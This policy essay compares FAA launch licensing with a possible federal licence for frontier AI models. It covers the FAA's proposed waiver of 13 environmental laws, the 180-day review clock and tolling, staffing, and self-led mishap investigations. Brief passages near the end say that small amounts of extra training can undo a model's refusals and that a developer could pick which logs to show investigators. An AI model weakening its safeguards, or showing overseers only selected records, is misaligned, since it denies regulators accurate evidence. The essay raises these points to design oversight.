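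The FAA's documents partly support SpaceX, because the agency dealt with the booms in its environmental re-evaluation. But that does not make the analysis unnecessary, since SpaceX had changed the flight and nobody had ever brought a booster that large back to land.

The FAA ended the delay by asking the Fish and Wildlife Service for a faster answer about Flight 5 alone, before the two agencies had finished consulting about the wider program. It also supplied new evidence, including sonic boom measurements from the Flight 4 booster's descent into the Gulf. The Space Bucket's *SpaceX Was Just Approved For Starship Flight 5* quotes the service's account of this request.

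The FAA approved the flight on October 12, and Starship flew the next day. The launch came about four weeks after the original estimate for the license and six weeks before the revised one. An earlier request for an answer covering only that flight might have saved more time, but the service could not have given one without adequate data on the sonic boom.

A year earlier, in September 2023, the head of the FAA's space office expected to finish the safety review for Starship's second flight by the end of October. But SpaceNews reported that the agency also had to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about the new deluge system. Finishing the safety review would therefore not have been enough to allow the launch.

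### The proposal to waive 13 laws

Executive Order 14335, which President Trump signed in August 2025, told the Department of Transportation to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews for launch and reentry licenses. The order also required the department to identify which of its activities fell outside the National Environmental Policy Act, according to *DOT Issues Proposed Rule to Waive Environmental Regulations for Space Launches* (2026).

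On July 30, 2026, the FAA went much further than speeding up reviews and published a proposal to waive the requirements of 13 laws for launch and reentry licenses, site licenses and experimental permits. The list includes NEPA, the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act, the Coastal Zone Management Act and the National Historic Preservation Act, along with laws that protect marine mammals, fisheries, rivers and ocean sanctuaries. The waiver would be automatic, so applicants would not have to request it. The FAA also asked whether it should add more laws, such as the Safe Drinking Water Act and the Migratory Bird Treaty Act.

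The FAA's main reasons are duplication and a growing workload. In *LIFTOFF* (2026), it forecast that licensed operations would more than double, from 214 in 2026 to 507 in 2036. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that government officials see potential for far more, with 10,000 licensed launches in 2035.

The duplication argument concerns launches from federal land, where the Air Force or NASA often has to study the same launch under NEPA before letting a company use its site. The FAA reasoned that if it waived NEPA only for its own license, the other agency would have to lead the study instead. The proposal therefore appears to extend the waiver to related federal decisions, including airspace closures and leases of federal land.

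The Commercial Space Federation (2026), the industry's main trade association, strongly supports the proposal. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, Scherer (2026) supports ending NEPA review but objects to a uniform waiver for every law and site (*Comments to Federal Aviation Administration Regarding Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Actions*). The Secure World Foundation backs modernization but wants the government to remain able to understand and manage environmental effects (*SWF Filing*, 2026).

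### The waiver power and the Seven County ruling

The FAA relies on a 1984 provision of the launch statute that lets the Secretary of Transportation remove, by regulation, a requirement of federal law as a condition of a license. The Secretary must first consult the head of the appropriate agency and find that the requirement is not necessary to protect public health and safety, property, national security or foreign policy. That list does not mention the environment, so harm to wildlife alone would not prevent a waiver.

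The proposal also cites *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision. A federal board had approved a railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah, after producing a 3,600-page impact statement. A lower court rejected the statement because the board had not looked closely enough at the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an agency need not study the effects of a separate project, particularly one outside its authority. It also told judges to defer more to agencies about how much to study.

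The Court also complained that opponents of construction had turned NEPA into a "blunt and haphazard tool" and called for a "course correction", a phrase the FAA borrowed. According to the law firm alert *Cleared for Launch*, the proposal compares the Court's correction of judicial review with the FAA's plan to correct its own use of NEPA.

The comparison is weak. The Court limited which effects an environmental study must cover, but a rocket's noise and exhaust are direct effects of the activity that the FAA licenses. The ruling gives the agency a good reason to write shorter studies, but only the launch statute could authorize it to stop writing them.

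### The objections

The California Attorney General's *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), filed jointly with four state agencies, argues that the statute does not authorize so broad a waiver. The statute refers to waiving "a requirement of a law" for "a license or permit", which California reads as permission to waive particular requirements for particular licenses. DarkSky International (2026) and two other conservation groups support that reading by quoting Representative Harold Volkmer, who helped write the 1984 bill and told the House that the department could waive specific requirements "on an individual basis with respect to any launch".

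This argument is weaker than it looks. Federal statutes often use the singular to include the plural, and an agency does not normally write a regulation for one flight. A neighboring paragraph of the launch statute separately lets the Secretary waive requirements for an individual applicant, so Volkmer may have been describing that power. A court could accept that the Secretary can waive a requirement for a whole class of licenses and still reject a waiver of 13 entire laws.

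The required finding is a harder problem for the FAA. California points out that the Clean Air Act exists partly to protect public health, and that the FAA cannot know the effects of rockets and launch sites that have not yet been designed or chosen. It also says the FAA did not explain which requirements of each law apply to launches or what would happen without them. The FAA could more easily defend a finding that a paperwork requirement under NEPA does not protect health than the same finding about limits on air pollution.

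California also had evidence that agencies could avoid duplicate studies without a waiver. For a recent expansion of Falcon launches at Vandenberg, the Air Force led a single environmental impact statement and the FAA cooperated. That review led to 17 pages of measures to reduce harm to air, water and wildlife. At a private site with no other federal agency involved, the waiver could mean no federal environmental study. California added that the 13 laws had never halted or obstructed any of its spaceports, although this does not rule out delays.

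The conservation groups raised wider dangers, including damage to the ozone layer, toxic propellants and falling debris. The ozone argument is useful because rockets release soot and metal particles directly into the upper atmosphere, and no local permit covers that. Their argument about explosions and debris is weaker because the FAA's safety review would still limit those risks. They also invoked the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make a decision of great national importance. Courts have upheld broad environmental waivers for the border wall, but the groups noted that Congress had expressly allowed the Secretary of Homeland Security to waive "all legal requirements" there.

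The public submitted 10,153 comments by August 7, according to FAA (2026) records, and the comment period closed on August 31. The FAA had apparently not issued a final rule by early December 2026. The statute requires the FAA to consult the EPA and the wildlife agencies but not to get their consent, and the FAA said it would complete the consultation before finishing the rule. Morgan Lewis warned companies that state, local and property law could still apply even after a final waiver, and lawsuits are likely.

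The FAA could address duplication with less legal risk by creating a categorical exclusion for repeat flights of a familiar rocket from an established site, while keeping full review for new sites and major changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed expanding its own exclusions and setting deadlines and page limits for NEPA studies.

### Where AI affects the environment

Every rocket launch makes noise and pollution, while releasing an AI model has almost no physical effect of its own. AI affects the environment mainly through the data centers that train and run models. These use a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling, and some have their own gas turbines or diesel generators.

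The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated in 2024 that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the US total. It projected that their share would reach between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028, a wide range that reflects planners' uncertainty about future demand. The figures cover all data centers, including those that store photographs or process payments, but the laboratory identified AI as a main cause of the growth.

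Developers get permission for data centers separately from any model release. A city or county decides whether the land is suitable, a state or local agency usually issues air permits for turbines and generators, and utilities and their regulators handle the grid connection. A federal environmental review under NEPA is usually necessary only if the project needs something from a federal agency, such as public land or a permit to fill a wetland, so many data centers on private land never go through one. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up the federal permits that large data centers need, partly by using categorical exclusions.

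### Whether a model license would trigger NEPA

If Congress required developers to get a federal license before releasing a frontier model and did not mention NEPA, the licensing agency would probably still have to comply with it. Since 2023, NEPA has defined a major federal action as one subject to "substantial Federal control and responsibility", and a license that officials can refuse would normally meet that test. The current voluntary review probably does not, because the White House maintains that the review grants no permission.

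Compliance might not take much work, since NEPA concerns the physical environment. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that nuclear regulators did not have to study whether fear of an accident at a restarted reactor would harm its neighbors psychologically. By the same reasoning, NEPA would not require an AI agency to study a model's effects on jobs, elections or computer security.

Electricity use has physical effects, but *Seven County* suggests that the agency could usually leave it out of its review. The data center is a separate project, and the agency would have no authority over its power supply. If the agency refused to license a model, the owner would probably use the same computers to run another one. The Supreme Court's decision also makes it much harder for opponents to win by arguing that a popular model increases demand for new data centers, as the Utah railway might have for new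 oil wells.

A license to develop a model would be harder to separate from the model's electricity use, because officials might be approving a particular training run at a data center the developer had built for it. The duty to study environmental effects could also grow if Congress let the agency impose conditions on energy use, since the agency could then act on what the study found. Giving the agency that power to make AI licensing greener could therefore lengthen the review for every applicant.

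The biological and cyber reviews would already examine whether a model could help a terrorist release a pathogen or sabotage a chemical plant. They would have better experts than an environmental review and could use classified evidence that a public environmental document could not contain. Because such attacks would damage the environment, someone might argue that the environmental review should cover them too. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether NEPA requires nuclear regulators to study terrorist attacks.

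The agency could use a categorical exclusion for most licenses. The Food and Drug Administration does this for many drug approvals, which are also federal permissions to sell a product, but it must still prepare an environmental assessment when extraordinary circumstances suggest a significant effect. An AI agency would need evidence to support its exclusion, and it would need a similar exception. An opponent could challenge either in court.

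An express exemption from Congress would be more secure, which matters because a lawsuit could easily last longer than the model stays in use. Congress exempted some federally subsidized semiconductor factories from NEPA in 2024. It should state the exemption for AI licenses itself. If it instead gave the agency a general power to waive unnecessary legal requirements, as it did for launches in 1984, opponents could later bring the same kind of lawsuits that the FAA now faces.

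### An environmental layer or better siting permits

There is a serious case for including environmental review in an AI license, because local officials judge one data center at a time and none of them is responsible for the combined effect on a regional grid or river. Some may also be reluctant to question a project that promises tax revenue. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines at a data center before it had an air permit for them, arguing that temporary units did not need one. The county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025, after they had become a public controversy. A federal model license would give the government leverage over developers that a county health department lacks.

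Tying environmental review to an AI license would give regulators leverage too late. By the time a developer applies to release a model, the developer has already used the electricity to train it, and the data center has been built. A data center may operate for decades and host many models, and one model may run in many data centers. The licensing agency would have to divide each building's pollution among models that might be gone within a year, and refusing to license one of them would not remove the turbines that power the building.

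The FAA's usual practice suggests that environmental review should focus on the data center rather than the model's release. A new spaceport on undeveloped land normally needs an environmental impact statement, which later licenses can reuse if the facts have not changed. The equivalent for AI is to study a data center before construction, when the developer can still choose another site, a cleaner power source or a cooling system that uses less water. Releasing a model adds no sonic boom or exhaust, so there is less reason to repeat the study at release than for a new rocket.

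Environmental effects are therefore a matter for siting and energy permits, and a model license should not depend on them. This leaves a gap, because *Seven County* also limits federal review of data centers. An agency deciding whether a developer can fill a wetland to build a data center might not have to study the separate power plant that would supply it. Congress or the states could close part of that gap by requiring large data centers to report their electricity use, water use and emissions every year. Regulators could then add up the effects across a region without delaying any model's release.

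## Why launch licenses are delayed

Waiving environmental studies would shorten some launch reviews, but companies also complain about the safety review and the talks they must hold with the FAA before applying. Federal law gives the FAA 180 days to decide on a license. A company can wait much longer without the FAA missing its deadline, because the 180 days cover only part of the wait.

### What the 180 days cover

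The FAA starts counting review time when it accepts an application, not when the company first asks for a license. Under the eCFR's *License Application Procedures*, a company must consult the FAA before it files. The FAA then screens the application and rejects it if it is too incomplete to evaluate. Once the FAA accepts the application, it can start its review, but it can still ask for more information.

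The FAA's *Pre-Application Consultation and Lifecycle Overview for Licenses and Permits*, a draft guidance document, divides the consultation into two stages, neither of which has a fixed length. First, FAA staff look at the company's planned operation, schedule and funding to judge whether the project is ready for detailed talks. If it is, the FAA assigns a team leader, and the company works out how it will meet each rule.

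Some of the hardest technical work happens during this consultation. Because the FAA must approve methods such as the flight safety analysis before it accepts an application, a dispute over an unfamiliar debris model could last months before the 180-day review begins. The environmental review also starts during the consultation.

After accepting an application, the FAA can stop counting days toward its deadline, which is known as tolling. Ground Based Space Matters' *For Whom the Clock Starts, For Whom it Stops, and Tolling* (2017) gives an example. On day 50, the FAA asks a company to name its safety official by April 5, which is day 60. The company answers on May 1. The FAA may keep working on the application in the meantime, but the 26 days between April 5 and May 1 do not count, so the deadline moves from August 3 to August 29.

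Ground Based Space Matters and the FAA's draft guidance both argue that tolling helps applicants, because the FAA would otherwise have to deny an incomplete application at 180 days. This is a good justification when the applicant has left something out. But the regulation also allows tolling when the FAA cannot continue "for any other reason", which seems broad enough to cover problems the applicant did not cause.

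A company does not get its license automatically if the FAA misses the deadline. The statute, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, requires a written decision that the applicant complies with the rules before a license can be issued. If the government has not decided after 120 days, it must tell the applicant which issues are holding up the decision, according to PolicyRisk's *License applications and requirements*. After 180 days without a decision, the FAA must notify one committee in the House and one in the Senate.

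A report to Congress is a mild penalty for missing the 180-day deadline. Automatic approval at the deadline would put more pressure on the FAA, but it could allow an unfamiliar rocket to fly before reviewers had finished assessing it. The FAA might also deny doubtful applications just before the deadline to protect itself. A denied applicant can request a hearing, or correct its application and ask the FAA to reconsider. The FAA then has at least 60 more days to decide.

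### A two-year wait that meets the deadline

The following invented case shows how these rules work together.

| Date | Event | Days counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2024 | The company contacts the FAA | 0 |
| September 9, 2024 | Detailed consultation begins | 0 |
| May 12, 2025 | The company files its application | 0 |
| June 2, 2025 | The FAA accepts the application | 0 |
| September 1, 2025 | The FAA pauses the count because debris data are missing | 91 |
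| October 31, 2025 | The company supplies the data | 91 |
| January 15, 2026 | The FAA issues the license | 167 |

The company has waited 731 days, but the FAA has used only 167 of its 180 days, so it has nothing to report to Congress. The other 564 days don't count toward the limit because 504 passed before the FAA accepted the application and 60 passed while the review was paused.

If Congress judges the FAA by the 180-day limit, the agency has a reason to keep a difficult project in consultation until approval is nearly certain, even if everyone acts in good faith. A company that objects can file anyway, but the FAA may reject the application.

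### What the figures show

By June 2025, the FAA had issued eight licenses under Part 450 and denied one application, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two of the eight reviews exceeded the 180-day limit. But an industry statement in Ex Terra JSC's *Industry Critical of the FAA for Space Launch Licensing Delays* said that every Part 450 license had "significantly exceeded" the limit, some by years. Much of the disagreement is about when the review begins, because the FAA starts counting after the consultation period, which the statement partly blamed for the delays.

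In 2024, FAA officials said the agency took an average of 151 days to issue a license. They did not specify whether this covered only Part 450 or also the older rules. If it covered both, the average for Part 450 alone could be much longer, because the industry conceded in a statement that the FAA had become faster under the older rules. Some reviews could also have run far past 180 days even though the average was lower.

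The FAA's best example is Blue Origin's New Glenn, a large new rocket that received its Part 450 license in 114 days. Kelvin Coleman, then head of the FAA's space office, cited the license in January 2025 as a sign of progress. New Glenn shows that a new rocket does not always need a long formal review, but it is a single case, and the 114 days presumably exclude the consultation.

The evidence about the consultation itself is mostly testimony. Dave Cavossa, president of the industry's main trade association, told a House hearing in 2024 that the consultation was "an endless back-and-forth process" that had lasted years for some companies. Two members of the House Armed Services Committee also said it could take years, according to Defense Daily's *Wittman and Graves Prod FAA to Rectify ‘Extensive Delays’ in Commercial Launch*. The Congressional Research Service found no analysis of the average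 length, only companies' reports of consultations lasting from months to years.

Companies with bad experiences have the most reason to complain, so their accounts may not be typical. The FAA could settle the question by publishing the dates on which each applicant first contacted the agency, filed its application and had it accepted.

The FAA has recently issued Part 450 licenses faster. It had issued four by November 2023, six by September 2024 and eight by June 2025. By March 2026 it had issued 14 (FAA, 2026). The last six came in about nine months, as companies hurried to replace their old licenses before the March deadline. Several of those six covered familiar rockets, such as SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Rocket Lab's Electron. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the FAA now handles new rockets faster.

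In 2023, SpaceX vice president William Gerstenmaier told a Senate committee that the switch to the FAA's Part 450 licensing rules put "the entire regulatory system" at risk of collapse. The warning was too strong, since the main operators made the switch in time. The FAA did not report how long other applicants waited while its staff handled the transfers.

Better data may come from GAO. In February 2025, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2025) asked it to measure the whole process, from a company's first contact with the FAA to the final decision, including the average, shortest and longest times that the company and the FAA each took to answer the other. GAO does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, and no audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general appears to have provided this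 data.

### Competing explanations

Companies often blame unclear rules for delays. Under Part 450's performance-based approach, an applicant may not know what evidence will satisfy the FAA. The agency publishes advisory circulars that describe acceptable methods. It had 28 in force for its space rules by June 2025, but they have not removed every doubt, as the confusion over conditional casualties showed.

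FAA officials attributed delays more to incomplete applications and new vehicles. Coleman said companies could speed up decisions by submitting thorough applications. His deputy, Michael O'Donnell, said the first four Part 450 licenses were all for new vehicles and needed "substantial iterations". Both expected reviews to become faster as companies and the FAA gained experience.

New Glenn fits that prediction, though experience can solve only part of the problem. FAA staff will learn how Part 450 works, but companies will keep designing new rockets, and each one may raise a question the agency has not answered before.

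A shortage of experts may also explain the delays. The FAA's space office had 158 staff in August 2024, and 65 to 70 percent of them worked on licensing. GAO found that the office had been below its authorized staffing in eight of the previous nine years, partly because it competes with rocket companies for the same engineers. New employees can need up to two years of training before they can evaluate some applications.

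A few applicants also take up much of the staff's time. Dan Murray, then a senior official in the office, said that 80 percent of its overtime, or hundreds of hours a month, went to SpaceX. This is reasonable because SpaceX flies far more than anyone else, but a start-up with an unfamiliar rocket may have to wait for reviewers who are busy with SpaceX.

A shortage of experts can also look like a problem with the rules or the applications. In July 2023, an industry working group that advises the FAA said the agency lacked the expertise to assess new methods and therefore asked operators for much more detail, in formats it preferred. An application might then seem incomplete because the reviewer was unsure how to judge it.

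The last explanation is that the FAA has to wait for other agencies. In July 2026, the FAA blamed "needless delays" on environmental studies and overlapping reviews. Some cases support this, including Starship's fifth flight, which waited for wildlife officials. But the FAA was arguing for its environmental waiver at the time, so it had a reason to stress this cause. The waiver would not help a company that was still waiting for the FAA to accept its flight safety method.

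The published figures give the length of some reviews but not who was responsible for the next step at any time, so they cannot show how much each cause contributes. The response times that Congress requested would help to separate slow applicants from slow officials. However, a company might take three months to answer because it had skipped an analysis or because it could not understand the question, and response times would not show which. A count of repeated questions would be more useful for distinguishing poor applications from unclear rules. If experienced companies kept failing on the same requirement, the wording would probably be at fault.

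The best-supported explanation for now is that Part 450 increased the need for expert judgment in an FAA office already short of experts. This explains the complaints about early talks over methods and the agency's slow start with new vehicles. But it is an inference from testimony and staffing records, and a few poorly prepared applicants could account for some of the longest waits.

### Incremental review and the chess clock

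Part 450 already allows incremental review, in which a company submits parts of its application separately. The company can ask the FAA to approve a safety method while engineers are still finishing the rocket. If the FAA objects, the company can change its plans before spending too much money on them.

The FAA must agree to the arrangement beforehand and sets the time limit for each part case by case. This makes the schedule flexible but weakens the protection that the 180-day limit gives the applicant. The FAA is also exempt from the duty to explain in writing what is outstanding when it misses the usual deadline. An early approval may not last, because a later change to the rocket can affect a method the FAA has already accepted.

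At the 2024 House hearing, Mike French, founder of the consulting firm Space Policy Group, suggested a "chess clock" that would count time against whichever side had the application. In the invented case above, suppose the company spent 300 of the 504 days before acceptance preparing material and the FAA spent the other 204 reviewing it. The FAA's total would be 371 days, including the 167 it used after acceptance, and the company's would be 360, including the 60-day pause. Congress would learn much more from these totals than from the official figure of 167 days.

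Either side could manipulate such a clock. An official could stop the FAA's time by sending a minor question, and a company could restart it by sending an incomplete answer. The system would also need to count other agencies' time separately, or the FAA would take the blame for delays at the State Department. Even so, the chess clock is the most useful first step, because it would show which of the other remedies the FAA needs. Officials could begin by recording the times without penalizing delays.

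An electronic system would make the records easier to keep. In September 2024 the FAA was developing a portal for license applications that would track questions and answers, but its status was unclear by June 2025. In October 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed letting companies submit launch applications electronically. Companies can already apply by email, so the change may save little time unless it also lets both sides follow an application's progress.

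### User fees and more staff

For fiscal 2025, Congress gave the FAA's space office about $42 million. Gerstenmaier had called for twice the funding, and SpaceX would have been one of the main beneficiaries. The administration's request for fiscal 2026 added only about $161,000 and no positions.

Launch companies could pay part of the cost. Federal law prohibited the FAA from charging them for launches and reentries unless Congress specifically allowed it. In June 2025, the Senate considered a capped fee for each flight based on payload weight. Many in the industry oppose fees, arguing that they would hurt new companies and make American launches more expensive than foreign ones.

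The design of the fee matters as much as the amount. A charge for each flight would fall mainly on SpaceX, which made 134 Falcon launches in 2024. That would match its heavy use of the office's overtime and the airspace. But a repeat flight may need little licensing work, while an application for a new rocket can take up several experts for months. Congress could instead charge for applications and license changes, with a discount for small companies. This would follow the FAA's costs more closely but would put more of the burden on companies that had not yet earned anything from launches.

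More money will not produce experienced reviewers quickly. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* announced a hiring initiative for the space office on November 5, 2026. Someone who joined that month might not be ready for the hardest applications until late 2028. Experienced staff would also have to train the new hires, so reviews could slow down at first.

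Contractors can help sooner. The FAA already gets technical analysis from the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. A contractor can check a debris model during a busy period, but only a government official can approve the license.

The office will need some combination of these remedies as the industry grows. Official traffic forecasts for the mid-2030s differ too widely to guide hiring, and the number of new vehicles better indicates how many expert reviewers the office will need.

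### Launch reviews and the pace of AI releases

In 2026, leading AI developers moved from one model to the next in around two or three months, much faster than the FAA licenses new rockets. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after announcing Mythos, and by September it was preparing Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had Astra under federal review about two months after releasing GPT-5.6.

A 180-day review of Mythos 5 that began on its release date, June 9, would have ended on December 6. By then, Mythos 5.1 would also have been awaiting approval. Even a 114-day review, as long as New Glenn's, would have ended on October 1. The 30 days of government access under Executive Order 14409 would fit between releases.

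These gaps exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a small update may need only a short check, like a repeat flight of a familiar rocket. Developers might also release fewer, larger updates if each one needed a license. That would reduce the number of reviews, but users would wait longer for improvements, including better security.

An AI agency with a short deadline would be tempted to move the difficult work into an earlier consultation, as the FAA does. Some of that would be sensible, because officials and a developer could agree on test methods and computer security while the model was still in training, leaving less to examine at the end. But Congress would need to see how long both the consultation and the formal review took. Otherwise, the agency could report 30-day decisions while developers waited for months.

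Staffing would be at least as hard for AI as for rockets. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, about a quarter of the FAA space office's budget. The comparison is rough because the figure is old and the NSA and other agencies have their own experts. But the executive order provided no new money for reviews, and CAISI must compete for staff with AI companies that can pay far more than the government.

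CAISI tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI quickly in the summer of 2026, but those cases were urgent and received unusual high-level attention. A permanent licensing office would have to handle several developers at once. It would also have less time to train its reviewers than the FAA has. If reviewers needed two years, as some FAA staff do, developers would replace their models several times before the training ended.

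## What happens after approval: changes, accidents and liability

An AI agency would carry out fewer reviews if one license could cover several versions of a model. Under Part 450, a launch operator can already use one license for many flights of a vehicle or a family of vehicles, from several sites, for up to five years. The older rules required a separate license for each launch site, according to the Congressional Research Service.

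### When a change needs new approval

What a company tells the FAA in its license application becomes binding. Under the rules in the eCFR, the FAA can revoke the license if a flight departs from the application. The FAA can also add conditions to the license at any time, inspect the work of the operator and its contractors, and listen to the countdown.

The operator normally sends the FAA details of the payload and route at least 60 days before each mission. Updated safety calculations are due 30 days before the flight, unless the original analysis still covers that flight. The FAA can then check that a flight fits the license without repeating the whole review.

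The operator must apply for a modification if it wants to fly in a way the license does not authorize, or if a statement that matters to public safety is no longer accurate. A change is "material" if it affects any of the following:

- the class of payload
- the type of vehicle
- the type or amount of hazardous material
- the flight path
- the launch or landing site
- any safety-critical system, procedure or standard

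The last item is the broadest. A small software change could require approval if the software controls flight abort, while a large change to the rocket's cameras might not.

An AI license would need a similar list, because a version number is a poor guide to what has changed. The developer chooses the number and can alter a model's behavior without updating it. The treatments below are one reasonable way to adapt the launch rule.

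| Change to the AI model | Why it could matter | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New training | It can add abilities or weaken the model's refusals | Repeat the main tests; require a modification if the results cross a set limit |
| New tools, such as web access | The model can do more with the abilities it has | Require a modification if it could newly act on outside systems |
| Wider access | More people could misuse the model | Require a modification if the approval relied on a limited group of users |
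| Removed safeguards | The evidence behind the approval no longer applies | Require a modification first |
| Published weights | The developer loses control of the model | Require a new license |

New training is the hardest change to regulate after approval. Even a little extra training can undo a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so exempting short training runs is risky. Test results are therefore a better trigger for a new review than the amount of computing power used.

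The rule should also let developers strengthen safeguards quickly, so that they don't have to leave a new jailbreak unfixed while officials consider the repair. Under Part 450, an operator can change its safety analysis in the last 30 days before a flight if the FAA has already approved its process for making such changes. An AI agency could likewise approve a process for urgent repairs and examine each repair afterward.

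### Licensing a model or its developer

Licensing each model separately would give reviewers a specific product to test, but they would repeat much of their work, because a developer's computer security, testing methods and staff may be nearly the same from one model to the next. Licensing the developer would let officials examine these once and then run shorter checks on each release.

The launch system combines the two approaches, since the FAA licenses an operator to fly a particular family of vehicles. This works because rockets in a family share engines, structures and software, so evidence from one flight is useful for the next. Two AI models with the same brand name may have much less in common. If a developer trains the second from scratch with more computing power, tests of the first are weak evidence of what the second can do.

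Two products can also share an underlying model, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. Reviewers could have tested the model's abilities once for both, but would have needed to judge each product's safeguards separately.

A family license for AI could therefore cover versions built on the same underlying model, as long as their test results stayed within approved limits. A new and more capable model would need its own review, although officials could reuse their findings about the developer. This would save the most time for companies that release many small updates and little for a new company with a single product, which would have to go through the full process.

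### Who investigates a launch accident

The FAA calls a launch accident a "mishap". The term covers nine outcomes, including death or serious injury, debris outside the planned area, the malfunction of a safety-critical system and failure to complete a flight as planned. Most mishaps therefore harm nobody. If an operator expects that a test may destroy its vehicle, it can agree with the FAA beforehand that the damage will not count as a mishap, provided that it stays within set limits and harms no outside person or property.

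Under a 2022 agreement, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, leads the investigation if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if debris hits outside property in a way that could have killed someone. The FAA leads in other cases but leaves most of the work to the operator. The operator follows the investigation plan it submitted with its license application, looks for the root cause, and reports to the FAA. FAA staff can attend the operator's meetings and see its data, and the FAA must approve the final report.

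In a December 2023 study of this process, GAO counted 50 mishaps in 433 launches between 2000 and mid-January 2023, a rate of about 12 percent. Half occurred in the last three years of that period, as traffic grew. One killed a crew member, and the NTSB led that investigation. The FAA was responsible for investigating the other 49, and in every case it let the operator investigate itself.

FAA officials told GAO that investigations by the agency's own staff would take 10 to 20 times longer than company-led ones because each company's vehicle is so specialized. Companies also have reasons to find the real fault, since another failure could drive away customers and raise their insurance premiums.

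But GAO found that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when an operator should lead and had never evaluated whether the process worked. Some of the 40 company reports that GAO read identified what had broken but not why. One gave only a structural failure as the cause. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center that the FAA had hired to review some of the investigations, found broader problems, including faults in one company's basic development process. NASA investigated two mishaps separately, and its findings were also broader than the operators'.

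The comparison is slightly unfair to the companies because the 40 reports predated the rule that made finding the root cause compulsory, and the FAA had asked Aerospace for wider observations. An operator's investigation can also change the company itself. After a Blue Origin rocket failed in September 2022, the investigation took a year and ended with 21 corrective actions, including organizational changes, according to the FAA (2023).

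FAA officials also told GAO they did not believe any company had ever failed to report a violation it found during an investigation. This is weak evidence, because an agency that relies on companies to report violations will rarely learn about the ones they hide. By September 2025 the FAA had evaluated and improved its process, but GAO was still waiting for the criteria.

### Returning to flight, and the case of Starship

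After a mishap, the operator's license remains in force, but the type of vehicle involved normally stays on the ground. According to the FAA's *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap*, flights can resume once the agency accepts the final investigation report, or earlier if it decides that the problem does not endanger the public. The FAA introduced the earlier option in 2020, after companies asked about it, and had used it four times by March 2023.

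Two Starship flights in 2025 show the risk of returning to flight early. On January 16, Starship exploded on its seventh test flight, and debris fell toward busy air routes over the Caribbean. Controllers closed the airspace for 86 minutes. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) used flight data to identify 21 planes that appeared to turn suddenly to leave or avoid the danger zone. The debris did not damage any of them.

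SpaceX flew Starship again on March 6, before the investigation had closed, and that vehicle also exploded over the Caribbean. Revill reported in *FAA Concludes Blue Origin, Space X January 'Mishap' Investigations* that the first investigation produced 11 corrective actions, which the FAA had verified SpaceX would complete before the March flight. SpaceX later said the two explosions had different causes, so waiting for the final report might not have prevented the second. Still, the FAA let an unreliable vehicle fly near the same air routes within two months, and Vogell and colleagues found that the agency did not try to suspend or revoke the license after the failures.

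A more recent case took about seven weeks. In May 2026, the booster on Starship's twelfth flight failed to slow down and hit the Gulf of Mexico at high speed. The FAA ordered an investigation five days later, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). The agency closed the case on July 13 after SpaceX identified four corrective actions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX's next test flight* (2026).

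### An explosion outside the license

The FAA's power to require an investigation depends on what the license covers. In April 2026, a New Glenn rocket left a satellite in the wrong orbit. The FAA required Blue Origin to investigate and cleared the rocket to fly again on May 22. Six days later, the next New Glenn blew up on the pad during an engine test. The FAA did not require an investigation, because the test was "not within the scope of FAA licensed activities", according to Astronomy's *New Glenn explosion* (2026). Blue Origin investigated anyway and found a problem with an engine's main oxygen valve, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026).

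The FAA's position is puzzling because, under Part 450, a launch normally begins when hazardous work such as loading propellant starts at the launch site. FAA officials had also told GAO that the license covers preflight work once a company has chosen a vehicle for a flight, and this test was preparation for a launch planned for June 4. The FAA can agree to a different scope in a particular license, which may explain the decision. As a result, an investigation was compulsory for a satellite in the wrong orbit but not for an explosion that wrecked the company's only New Glenn pad.

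An AI license that covered only released models would have the same weakness. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a model OpenAI had not yet released. Congress could require licensed developers to report and investigate serious incidents during internal testing, even if they needed no permission to run the tests.

An AI developer, like a rocket company, would probably have to do much of the investigation because it has the records and understands the system. GAO's findings suggest that someone independent should check both kinds of investigation. For AI, that reviewer would need direct access to the model and its logs, because otherwise the developer could choose which conversations to show. The NTSB publishes its reports as far as the law allows, while the FAA keeps the Aerospace reviews private to protect company secrets. An AI agency could publish the cause and the remedy but withhold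 details that would help attackers.

### Penalties

The FAA can suspend or revoke a license if the operator has not substantially complied with the rules, or if doing so is necessary to protect public safety, property, national security or foreign policy. It can also suspend a license after a serious or fatal injury if further flights would probably cause more such injuries. That suspension must be as short as possible.

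The FAA can also fine operators. In 2024 it proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 over two launches in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. A fine that size is unlikely to influence a large company, which loses far more if its rocket cannot fly. A leading AI developer would probably also fear a fine less than losing permission to offer its main product. However, a regulator may hesitate to withdraw that permission if many hospitals or businesses depend on the model. It would need milder options, such as limiting new customers or switching off one dangerous tool.

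### Withdrawing an AI model

After an accident, a developer that hosts its own model can restore an older version, add a filter, remove a tool, restrict access to trusted customers or shut the service down, as Anthropic did in June 2026. In this respect, a hosted model is easier to control than a rocket in flight, because the developer can stop it everywhere at once.

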